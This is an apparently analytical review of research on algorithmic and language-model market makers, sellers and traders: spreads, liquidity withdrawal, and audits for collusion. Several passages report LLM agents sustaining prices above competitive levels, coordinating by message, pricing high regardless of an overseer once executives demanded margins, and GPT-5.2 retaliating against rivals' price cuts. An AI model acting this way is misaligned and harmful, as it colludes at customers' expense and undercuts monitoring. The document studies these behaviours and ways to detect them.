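The Glosten-Milgrom example shows why herding is usually a mistake when a market maker updates its quotes after each order. After three buys, the bid is 69.2 and the ask is 83.5. Suppose the next trader has a private hint about the value that is right 70% of the time. If the hint is favorable, the asset is worth about 88.7 to her and she should buy. If it is unfavorable, the asset is worth about 59.1 to her and she should sell. A trader who herds buys even when the hint is unfavorable, paying 83.5 for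 an asset worth about 59.1 to her. The three earlier buys are no reason to ignore the hint, because the quotes already reflect them.

If language models herd less than people, their orders should be more balanced, and a market maker should accumulate less inventory. Their orders would also contain more information, which would make prices more accurate but would mean the market maker needs a wider spread to break even.

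The result does not contradict Ross and colleagues. Herding means copying other traders, but traders who never look at each other can still act alike if they read the same news in the same way. The models that followed the false comments were not copying anyone. A model that relies on its own information helps keep order flow balanced only if other traders have different information or interpret it differently.

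### Withdrawn quotes

In most stock markets, liquidity comes from a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Traders can add or cancel offers at any time. In *Agentic Limit Order Books*, Rosenzweig (2026) simulated an order book in which programs trained by reinforcement learning supply all the liquidity. These programs are close to market makers, but they are not language models.

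The simulated market has three kinds of participant:

- Liquidity providers place and change offers to maximize their trading profit. Each sees the book to a certain depth, measured in price steps from the best bid and ask. Once its inventory passes 50 units in either direction, it starts trading at other participants' prices to reduce it.
- Scalpers do the same but see only the two best prices on each side. The market needs at least three of them, since with fewer the best bid and ask do not form reliably and the book collapses at once.
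- One customer sends a random buy or sell order of up to 50 units at each step.

Rosenzweig ran every combination of settings 10,000 times, for 100,000 steps each. Below a critical number of liquidity providers, one side of the book emptied completely in more than 90% of runs. The critical number was the same however deep into the book the providers could see. Above it, the market usually worked well unless there were too many providers for the depth they could see. Then their offers locked into place, and the price almost stopped moving and responded little to orders, even though there were plenty of quotes. When providers could see ten price steps into the book, volatility was 0.005 steps with 29 providers, compared with 0.43 with 14.

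The effect of a single large order depended on how volatile the market already was. Rosenzweig inserted a purchase of 200 units near the start of a run and compared later prices with those in runs without it. When volatility was below about 4.2 price steps, the effect faded. Above that level, the purchase set off further price moves that sustained themselves. People who worry about fragile liquidity would expect a large order to start such a cascade when the market is already volatile.

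The apparent safety of having enough providers depends on customers' buy and sell orders balancing. Rosenzweig notes that if customers mostly buy or mostly sell, any fixed number of providers eventually fills up and the book collapses. Twenty providers can absorb a net 1,000 units before they all pass their limits. If 60% of orders are buys and the average order is 25 units, customers buy a net 5 units per step and reach that total after only 200 steps. Providers can pass inventory to each other, but their combined inventory shrinks only when customers trade in the other direction.

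Even when random orders are equally likely to be buys or sells, an imbalance builds up. If order sizes are spread evenly up to 50 units, total buys and sells typically differ by about 9,000 units after 100,000 orders. The providers in the stable markets must therefore have held far more than their limits, or the orders must have been more balanced than random orders would be. Real market makers with strict limits might run out of capacity sooner than the simulation suggests.

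The customer's orders also contain no information, so the simulation leaves out adverse selection, the other main reason to withdraw. Adverse selection makes the improvement in prices that Ross and colleagues found look less benign, because replacing noise traders with well-informed language models also removes the customers who pay for liquidity. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, raising the share of informed traders from 20% to 60% triples the opening spread from 20 to 60. That spread would narrow quickly as trades revealed the news, but Q-learning market makers could keep it wide for longer, since the ones Colliard and colleagues studied were slow to narrow their spreads after a shock.

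Several market makers that use the same model might also withdraw together. Suppose five market makers each stop quoting 10% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all five are absent at once 0.001% of the time, but if they react identically to the same news, all five are absent 10% of the time. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens with language models that were free to stop quoting.

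The nearest evidence comes from models deciding whether to trade at all. In a second, preregistered study, Li and Bandyopadhyay presented six new company events both as facts alone and with one favourable and one unfavourable opinion added. With the opinions, all three models traded less on average, and buy orders fell by more than half. In the main sample, the agents' net purchases fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. A few balanced sentences made different models hold back at the same time. But these agents were free not to trade, and some were told to preserve their capital. A language model told to quote continuously might keep quoting, as Lopez-Lira's market makers kept to their prescribed spreads.

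A technical failure could also make quotes vanish, even if no model makes a bad decision. The UK survey suggests that many firms depend on the same suppliers. According to 凤凰网, outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important, and three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms say they understand these outside systems in depth. A faulty update at one supplier could therefore disrupt trading at several firms at once, even while people still make the trading decisions.

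The Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, to observe how language models trade in an artificial market. They started the project partly out of concern that firms using the same models will make the same decisions. Its agents are portfolio managers, so the project could show whether language models produce wrong prices or one-sided orders, but not whether they would keep quoting as market makers under stress.

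## What a wide spread does and does not show

A market maker may quote a wide spread because many of its customers are informed, because the asset's value can move a long way, or because it charges more than it needs to break even. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, the asset turns out to be worth 50 more or 50 less than the opening estimate. A market maker that quotes 20 above and 20 below that estimate breaks even if 40% of traders are informed. It also breaks even if only 20% are informed but the value can move by 100. If 20% are informed and the value moves by 50, the competitive half-spread is 10 and the other 10 is markup, whether it comes from a learning error or collusion.

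Three studies from 2026 help separate these causes. All three use learning algorithms as market makers, and language models may adjust their quotes differently. The competitive spread in a given market is the same for both, because it doesn't depend on who is quoting.

### A better-informed rival

A market maker might also quote a wide spread because a competitor knows more than it does. In *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, Oliver Oberle, Damien Berriaud and Roger Wattenhofer tested this in a simulated market that switches between buying pressure and selling pressure. Under buying pressure, an average of 2.5 buy orders and 0.9 sell orders arrive at each step, and the price tends to rise by 0.78. A market maker that sells then usually loses money as the price rises, but buying does it no harm. The pressure stays the same from one step to the next 80% of the time, so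 anyone who knows its direction can predict the next price move.

One market maker receives a private signal about the direction. The signal's precision is the chance that it is right, which ranges from 50% to 100%. The other market makers receive no signal but see everyone's quotes. A background quote on each side, fixed at 0.67 from the market price, represents the rest of the market. Orders go to the available quotes at random, but quotes closer to the market price are more likely to be chosen.

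To check their learning method, Oberle and colleagues first computed the exact solution for a version with a single market maker, working backwards from the last of its 200 steps. After a charge for holding inventory, an uninformed market maker can earn at most 117.91 per episode, and a perfectly informed one can earn at most 161.54. Perfect information therefore raises the maximum by 43.63, or 37%. Their reinforcement learner reached 94 to 96% of the best possible result.

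They then trained three market makers together, ten times at each level of precision:

| Signal precision | Informed market maker's spread | Uninformed market makers' spread | Informed profit | Uninformed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.56 | 2.62 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 2.62 | 51.6 | 45.5 |
| 85% | 2.45 | 2.61 | 66.0 | 45.9 |
| 100% | 2.29 | 2.59 | 94.5 | 39.3 |

The informed market maker narrowed its spread by 11% and doubled its profit, while the other two barely changed their spreads. Oberle and colleagues had decided in advance to count any change smaller than half a price step, about 4% of the spread, as no response. The uninformed spread stayed within that margin. The informed spread changed by more, which shows that the test could detect a response. The uninformed market makers also did not widen their spreads significantly in any other version, including those with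 two or four market makers, larger quotes, or more or less background liquidity.

The informed market maker avoids harmful orders and leaves more of them to its uninformed competitors, which gives them a reason to widen their spreads. But the informed market maker also quotes a tighter spread, so a competitor that widens loses more of its customers.

The first force was weak in the main version. Oberle and colleagues measured how many more units each market maker sold per step under buying pressure than under selling pressure. As the signal improved, this excess fell from 0.217 to 0.005 for the informed market maker. It rose only from 0.215 to 0.222 for the uninformed ones, because the background quote absorbed most of the harmful orders. In another version, the background quote widened after losses and absorbed less. The uninformed market makers' excess rose from 0.315 to 0.346, but they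 still did not widen their spreads. Oberle and colleagues conclude that the second force offset the first. That is plausible, but a 10% rise is modest, and a rival that passed on many more harmful orders might have a different effect.

Weaker competition widened spreads. When the researchers cut the weight of the background quote from twice its normal level to a quarter of normal, the uninformed market makers' spread rose from 2.51 to 2.90 and their profit from 25.5 to 86.4. The rival's information changed that profit by only about 6. At the lowest weight, the uninformed market makers even narrowed their spreads as their rival became better informed.

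### Why they skew instead

A market maker can reduce its share of harmful orders by widening its spread or by skewing its quotes, but widening also loses it harmless orders. Suppose all three market makers quote 1.3 from the market price on both sides, for a spread of 2.6. Under the game's rules, each has about an 18% chance of winning the next order. If one expects buying pressure and moves both its quotes out to 1.5, its chance falls to 14% for both harmful buy orders and harmless sell orders. If it instead moves its ask to 1.5 and its bid to 1.1, its spread stays at 2.6, and it wins 14% of the harmful orders and 23% of the harmless ones.

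The uninformed market makers learned to skew their quotes in the same direction as the informed one. To measure the benefit, Oberle and colleagues replaced one uninformed market maker's strategy with simple rules and tested them against a perfectly informed rival. A fixed quote earned 24.2 less than the learned strategy. Widening the spread whenever competitors' skew strongly hinted at the direction cut the shortfall to 18.2, while copying the direction of their skew cut it to 4.5.

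A market maker that cannot skew has a reason to widen. As the rival's signal improved, the best fixed distance between a quote and the market price rose from 1.58 to 2.0, the widest the game allowed. A language model whose instructions allow only a symmetric spread would be in the same position. One that is free to skew might still widen, because textbooks advise widening against informed customers and the model could mistakenly apply that advice to an informed competitor. Nobody appears to have tested this.

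Market makers also skew their quotes in response to informed customers. *Market Making with Fads, Informed, and Uninformed Traders* (Barucci, Mathieu and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025) works out the best quotes for a single market maker when the price sometimes strays from the asset's underlying value and some customers can tell when it has. If the price is too high, informed customers mostly sell. The market maker then lowers its bid and brings its ask closer to the market price, even if it holds no inventory. Its spread also widens when informed customers trade on larger mispricings. But according to Oberle and colleagues, a larger share of informed customers widens the spread only slightly, and their information mainly affects the skew.

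### Why theory predicted wider spreads

The closest theory had pointed towards wider spreads. *Bid-Ask Price Competition with Asymmetric Information between Market Makers* (Calcagno and Lovo, 2005) models a market maker that knows the asset's value and competes with others that do not. The best quote wins the whole order, and no customer is informed. Suppose the asset is worth 0 or 100 and an uninformed market maker asks 50. If the value is 0, the informed market maker can undercut that quote and make the sale. If the value is 100, the informed one won't sell at that price, and the uninformed one sells an asset worth 100 for 50. This winner's curse makes uninformed market makers quote more cautiously.

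Oberle and colleagues first allocated orders at random, which weakens the winner's curse, so they repeated the experiment with a rule that fills the best quote first. The uninformed market makers still did not widen their spreads. However, each quote was good for only one unit, and later orders went to the next-best quote. The informed market maker could not take every harmless order, whereas it can in Calcagno and Lovo's model.

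In both studies, uninformed market makers follow the informed one's quotes. Calcagno and Lovo cite evidence of this from currency trading in the 1990s, when Deutsche Bank's quotes led those of other banks before interventions by Germany's central bank.

Two features of the game limit how far the result generalizes. The total amount of harmful order flow is fixed, so a better signal changes only who trades against that flow, and customers keep arriving however wide the quotes are. The learned strategies were also not optimal. A replacement that started from a strategy trained without seeing rivals' quotes earned 12 to 25 more per episode, mostly by holding less inventory, though its spread did not change with the rival's signal either.

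### More informed customers

When customers are informed, the total harmful order flow is no longer fixed. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) varied the share of informed order flow in a simulated order book with four learning market makers, two of which received a rough estimate of the asset's value. Quotes and trades determine the market price in this simulation, so informed orders also push it towards the asset's value. In Barucci and colleagues' model, the market price moves regardless of what customers do.

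The table adds up the four market makers' average final wealth in a calm market and in one where the asset's value was four times as volatile.

| Informed share | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.8 |

The market makers did worst when almost nobody was informed. In one run with 1% of traders informed, the price stayed above the asset's value for much of the first half, and all the market makers lost money when it fell back. In a run with 95% informed, the price was rarely more than one or two price steps from the asset's value, and inventories stayed small. A few informed traders can profit from wrong quotes, but they are too few to keep the price close to the asset's value.

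The difference between 1% and 10% informed traders is large in both markets, but the trend above 10% is much less certain. In the volatile market, the total was 2.7 when 99% of traders were informed and 12.8 when all of them were. A change of one percentage point can hardly explain that difference, so the results at high shares must be very noisy.

Differences in the informed share explained less than 5% of the variation in each market maker's average spread. The two market makers with an estimate of the asset's value quoted the widest spreads in the calm market, about 2.8 price steps compared with 2.4 and 2.6 for the others, but in Oberle and colleagues' game the informed market maker quoted the narrowest spread. An observer therefore cannot tell from the width of a spread whether a market maker knows more or less than its competitors.

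Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin do not calculate a break-even spread, so the profits, which include a rebate on every trade, may also include a markup. During training, their four market makers shared a component that estimated future profits using the asset's true value and everyone's positions. Oberle and colleagues trained their market makers separately because they believe such sharing introduces coordination that a competitive market lacks.

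### Volatility widens every spread at once

Market makers can also widen their spreads together without coordinating. Onger and Foscari model a market in which every customer knows the asset's value and always trades. They prove that the competitive spread in this market grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the asset's value, provided the shape of the value's distribution stays the same.

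Suppose an asset's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. Customers buy if it is above 50, the midpoint of the quotes, and sell if it is below. The asset is then worth 55 on average when they buy and 45 when they sell, so those are the break-even quotes and the spread is 10. If the range doubles to between 30 and 70, the break-even quotes become 60 and 40, and the spread doubles to 20. Every market maker makes the same adjustment, and none profits from it. The Glosten-Milgrom spread also doubles when the possible change in value doubles.

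A spread can follow volatility without being competitive. In Onger and Foscari's simulations, two learning market makers widened their spreads almost in proportion to volatility but stayed above the theoretical level. The coarse price steps, each a tenth of the price range, may explain part of the gap.

Market makers in US government bonds widened their spreads at the same time in April 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, reports that spreads widened markedly after the tariff announcement of 2 April and that the quantity on offer at the best prices fell to its lowest level since March 2023. Both measures recovered after President Trump postponed most of the tariffs on 9 April. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (2025), Michael Fleming compared volatility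 with the price change per $100 million of net buying, week by week since 2005, and found that the weeks of 2025 fitted the historical pattern. Volatility can thus explain the episode without any coordination, but this comparison would not reveal a markup that market makers had always added in volatile periods.

### What a collusion test needs to know

Onger and Foscari warn that tests for algorithmic collusion could wrongly flag market makers as coordinating when they widen their spreads at the same time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes one such test, in which an auditor examines each seller's own price record. The auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another. A large missed gain counts against the seller, because a competitive firm would have taken it.

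This audit does not look for prices that move together, so market makers would not fail it just for widening their spreads at the same time. They could fail wrongly, though, if the auditor uses the wrong cost. Suppose two market makers both quote a half-spread of 20 on a volatile day, when 20% of traders are informed and the value can move by 100. They break even, and undercutting would lose them money. An auditor who still assumes that the value moves by 50 would calculate that each earns 5 per arriving trader and could have earned 9 by quoting 19, and would therefore fail both.

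An auditor can also mistake collusion for a response to informed traders. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, audited Q-learning sellers that had settled on prices above the competitive level. The sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but they could pass when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. The problem is probably worse with market makers than with these sellers, because much of a market maker's cost is adverse selection, which nobody observes directly. Two market makers that collude at a half-spread of 20 on a calm day would pass if the auditor accepted that 40% of traders might be informed.

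An auditor therefore has to control for volatility, but without removing every part of the spread that moves with it. Colliard and colleagues' programs widened their spreads with volatility even when no client was informed and the competitive spread was zero. Learning errors caused that markup, and a statistical adjustment based on past spreads would remove part of it along with the legitimate cost. A safer method is to calculate the break-even spread at each level of volatility and subtract only that from the observed spread.

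### Evidence that would separate the causes

In the opening example, three markets produced the same half-spread of 20, and so the same spread of 40, but they differ in what happens after a customer buys. The last column assumes that the market maker keeps its markup unchanged.

| Market | Profit per arriving trader | Rise in estimated value after a purchase | Next spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% informed, value moves by 50 | 0 | 20 | 34.5 |
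| 20% informed, value moves by 100 | 0 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 20% informed, value moves by 50, markup of 10 | 10 | 10 | 39.2 |

A wide spread can come from a markup, a large share of informed traders, or large moves in value. Profit distinguishes a markup from the other two causes, and a loss shows that even a wide spread is too narrow. The speed at which the spread narrows distinguishes a large informed share from large moves in value, because each trade reveals more about the value when more traders are informed. That speed hardly distinguishes large moves in value from a markup, since the figures for those two cases, 38.5 and 39.2, are almost the same.

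Measuring profit takes many trades. With a markup of 10 in the calm market, profit on a single trade has a standard deviation of about 49, so an observer needs roughly 100 independent trades before the average profit is twice its standard error. If the value can move by 100, the same markup takes about 400 trades to detect. Markups are therefore hardest to detect in volatile markets, where even competitive spreads are wide.

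The realised spread is less noisy because it uses the price soon after the trade instead of the asset's final value. But it can also include payment for inventory risk, which rises with volatility, so a positive realised spread on a volatile day does not prove market power. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the cost of inventory to zero, or change the number of competitors while keeping the customers the same. If the spread then narrows, the original spread included a markup. A test for enforcement can then show whether that markup comes from collusion or a learning error.

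## Whether language models enforce high prices

Language models often keep prices above the competitive level when they sell goods. Most studies that report this measured only prices and profits, which do not show whether a seller would have earned less by undercutting its rivals. Tran and Yu tested this directly in October 2026 and found that few language models enforce high prices. In all these experiments, the models were sellers of goods or informed traders, not market makers.

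### Sellers that charge too much

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning sellers. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The two products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself, and then chose a price. The agents' instructions did not mention collusion.

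Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" wording added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the "undercutting" wording added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting wording. The profit wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the profit wording also said that a lower price would sell more, so the undercutting wording emphasized something that agents knew without it.

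In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from competition to monopoly, and the agents earned 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, ran a similar two-seller market with prompts in English and Portuguese. Prices settled above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, but the prompt language influenced the outcome.

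Two copies of one model might settle on a high price more easily than two different models. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using markets with four firms and four cheap models, with reasoning set to the lowest level each provider allowed. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model.

| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit earned |
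|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT firms earned nothing extra because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Mixed markets with Gemini, which opened at the highest prices, were more profitable than single-model markets of the same models. Those with Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, were less profitable. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market.

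In Lee's mixed markets, prices stayed high with little punishment. Gemini kept the price up while the Claude and DeepSeek firms priced a few cents below it and earned more. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price after a new undercut only about one time in five. In this market, a firm that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three keep theirs unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. A punishment that comes one time in five would have to be severe or long to deter such a cut.

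A market maker that led prices in this way would lose all its customers if they always took the best quote. But language models can keep prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller serves everyone. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depended on what information the agents received and how they set prices. Agents that chose one price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results, and every 25 periods they gave a list of prices with a probability for each. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A language model quoting on an exchange would see its rivals' quotes, so in that respect it would resemble the agents that kept prices high.

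*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in this group that most resembles an exchange. GPT-4.1 agents acted as five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at 80, and five buyers, who valued it at 100. They submitted offers over 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot per round. In some sessions the sellers could message each other. In some of those sessions, an overseer checked the messages for collusion, or the chief executive demanded high margins in a note.

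| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure for margins | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more and asked higher prices, but sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they made about 79 of a possible 150 trades without messages, 43 with messages, and 23 when the chief executive pressed them for high margins. That pressure raised prices far more than the messages did, and once it was applied, the overseer made no difference to prices.

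Agrawal and colleagues treat 90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone is willing to trade at any price from 80 to 100, so a price of 96 may reflect hard bargaining as much as collusion. The sellers also knew exactly what the metal was worth to them, unlike a market maker facing informed traders.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

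Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment. They split the GPT-4 agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, its price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

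The agents thus followed their plans, though only slightly. But a seller's fear of a price war doesn't show that its rival would start one, so Fish and colleagues examined whether one seller's price cuts were followed by the other's. With the profit wording, a price cut of 1 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.10 by the other in the next period, compared with 0.02 with the undercutting wording.

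Other results fit poorly with the idea that punishment keeps prices high. When one seller had the profit wording and the other the undercutting wording, the second priced lower and earned more, so any punishment it received was mild. Fish and colleagues also tried telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this weakens collusion, because a threat of future losses matters less to a seller that values later profit less. The average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. They take this as a sign that high prices are robust, but it could equally mean that threats weren't keeping prices high or that the agents ignored a vague instruction.

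Tran and Yu point out that prices also move together when nobody punishes anyone. A seller that cares only about current profit usually lowers its price when a rival does. Tran and Yu ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in the same market and told it to consider only the current period, so it had no reason to punish. Its prices still followed the rival's, with a coefficient of 0.21, twice the figure that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of reward and punishment.

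### Forcing an agent to undercut

Tran and Yu's audit creates the undercut that the ordinary price record may never contain. It works in four steps:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and all the random numbers still to come.
2. In the copy, replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period.
3. Let both versions continue. They differ only because of the forced cut, apart from small inconsistencies in how the models run.
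4. Measure how much lower the rival's price is in the copy than in the original, and whether the agent that cut gained or lost.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the audit forces one of them to charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, a full match of the cut. A seller that cares only about current profit would have a response of about 0.4 at these prices, so only a larger response is a sign of punishment.

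The next table shows what the cut is worth, based on the study's demand formula with 100 potential customers. The calculation assumes that the firm that cut its price goes back to 1.81 after one period and that the rival's response also lasts one period. Without the cut, each firm would earn 32.8 per period.

| Rival's response | Profit in the period of the cut | Profit in the next period | Total gain from the cut |
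|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 32.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 of the cut | 36.7 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Full match | 36.7 | 23.0 | −5.9 |

A price cut is unprofitable if the rival fully matches it. But a rival that isn't trying to punish the cut also cancels the gain, so profit alone does not reliably show whether a rival is punishing, and Tran and Yu also look at the size of the response. By the same arithmetic, the response that Fish and colleagues measured with the profit wording, which faded over several periods, would have cost the firm that cut its price about 2 in total, so undercutting would still have been profitable.

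The first of three further checks on the result uses agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rival or an agent told to consider only the current period. If these agents produce the same high prices, a collusive strategy is not the explanation.

The second check changes the units, for example by multiplying all costs and values by ten. Any equilibrium, collusive or not, scales by the same factor. The check can therefore detect an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost, because that is close to the competitive markup when the cost is 1 and far too little when it is 10.

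Finally, the audit has to detect agents that are known to punish. Q-learning sellers punished in the study by Calvano and colleagues, and Schildknecht's *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) has since reproduced their price wars. In Tran and Yu's audit, these sellers had a response of 1.3, and undercutting them lost money. A language model instructed to punish had a response of 1.72. The Q-learning sellers also cut their prices after a rival raised its own, so they react to any departure from the usual price, not only to undercutting.

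### What training teaches a seller

Tran and Yu trained small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, on this market with different partners. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged a median price of 8.60 and ignored its rival. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself and ran the audit. The table shows the first run with each partner when training counted later profits. Profits and gains are multiples of what a seller earns in one period at the competitive price.

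| Partner in training | Usual price | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent that trained with a copy of itself learned to charge a fixed markup of 0.50 over its cost. It ignored its rival and kept nearly the same markup when all prices were ten times higher.

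The agent in the second row trained against tit-for-tat, a rival that charges whatever the agent charged one period earlier. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one period and then brings the price down for both, so the agent learned to keep its price high. But it did not learn to punish undercutting, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. When it played against a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, and either could have profitably undercut the other. All three training runs ended this way.

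To teach the agent to punish cheating, Tran and Yu built a rival that charges the monopoly price but undercuts it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. A price war stops the cheating for ten periods. To start one, the agent has to respond with a price at least 0.1 below both the rival's reduced price and the competitive price, which costs it about a quarter of one period's competitive profit. Over a 16-period session, starting a war after every cut earns 15% more than never responding, while matching each cut earns about 9% more than never responding.

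The agents learned to match price cuts only because doing so was profitable against a rival that undercut them. But an agent that matches every cut also enforces a high price when it trades against a copy of itself. Tran and Yu found enforcement in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of those four. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

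Matching a rival's price cut is a weak punishment for it. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms gain when the price falls a little. Cuts of 20% lost money. In three other runs, the copies matched in full, and a 10% cut was still profitable. Each copy adopted the other's last price, so they swapped the low price back and forth, and the one that had cut was the cheaper firm every other period. In the last two runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below.

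No language model learned the price war on its own, although the war would have earned more than matching. Training can strengthen only actions that a model tries, and in each run the models tried the war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a war, the agents learned it in all four runs, but in three of them they mostly used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. Q-learning programs, which try every price and had about 30 times as much experience, found the war in 49 of 50 runs.

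Matching was easier to learn because the prompt included the rival's last price. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt, 16 of 19 trained agents opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97% of sessions. A language model that quotes prices would also see its rivals' bids and asks, so it might readily learn to match them. In a market with informed traders, it might also match them because a rival's new quote contains new information, and a test of market makers would have to allow for this.

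Agents that only respond to the threat of punishment and agents that carry it out both charged 2.00 in nearly every period and earned the same profits, so prices and profits do not distinguish them. When Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market, the price was still 2.00, and only the forced price cuts showed which firm was enforcing it.

### Models with only a prompt

Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models as sellers, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. They used Fish and colleagues' wording about profit and had the model reason at length. Its response to a 10% price cut was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller that cares only about current profit. When told to consider only the current period, it did not punish the cut, which suggests that the punishment was strategic. The profit figures were too noisy to show whether the price cut lost money.

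Even so, GPT-5.2 rarely sustained a cartel. Two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. One ended above the monopoly price, one ended with the two firms charging different prices, and two settled at low prices. In the other two, prices were still falling when the sessions stopped after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, not significantly above it. Fish and colleagues' 300-period runs with the same model averaged 1.22 times the competitive level, so the two studies differ less in their profits than in their conclusions.

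The open models mostly followed rules that had little to do with the market. With Tran and Yu's own prompt, their average prices ranged from about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, to far above the monopoly price. Multiplying all prices by ten changed the result for six of the seven set-ups, so these agents were reacting to the numbers themselves. Some of them wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers, but none retaliated. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and it wrote about these topics in 46% of its answers.

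### Informed traders

Tran and Yu also ran the audit on informed traders in their Kyle market, where a formula served as the market maker. They define a trader's intensity as its order size per unit of mispricing. Intensity is 0.71 for each of two competitors and 0.53 for each member of a cartel. In this market, the audit forces one trader to raise its intensity and records whether the other does too.

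In the main runs, the formula kept price impact at the level that is correct when the traders compete, so a cartel's extra profit would come from the market maker, not the noise traders. If noise and values both have a standard deviation of 1, the market maker would go from breaking even to losing about 0.06 per period.

No language model punished a rival for deviating unless its instructions told it to. None of the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders showed a significant response to a forced deviation, while traders instructed to punish clearly responded. Another 116 tests are less informative because the traders saw only the total order flow. In those tests, noise hid a rival's orders so well that even traders instructed to punish barely reacted.

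The best model competed almost exactly as the theory predicts. This table gives intensities in a market with twice as much noise, where all the benchmarks double.

| | No rival | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Competition | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

With one rival, GPT-5.4-nano traded even less than a cartel member would. But it traded about half as much as it did alone whether it had one rival or two, and it did not respond when a rival traded more aggressively. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb about sharing the market.

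Qwen3-0.6B traders trained with their own copies learned an even simpler rule, which was to order exactly the value shown in the prompt, an intensity of 1. In the noisier market this is close to the cartel's 1.06, and the traders earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. A separate training run with normal noise produced the same rule, but there an intensity of 1 is well above the competitive 0.71, and the traders earned only 0.30 times the competitive profit. In the noisier market, Tran and Yu got the same rule when training ignored later profits, so the threat of retaliation did not cause it.

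Traders were also trained against a scripted informed trader that punished aggressive orders. They learned to trade less aggressively, and two copies of one of them traded near the cartel level. Neither copy responded when the audit made the other trade more aggressively, so they had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, like the sellers trained against tit-for-tat.

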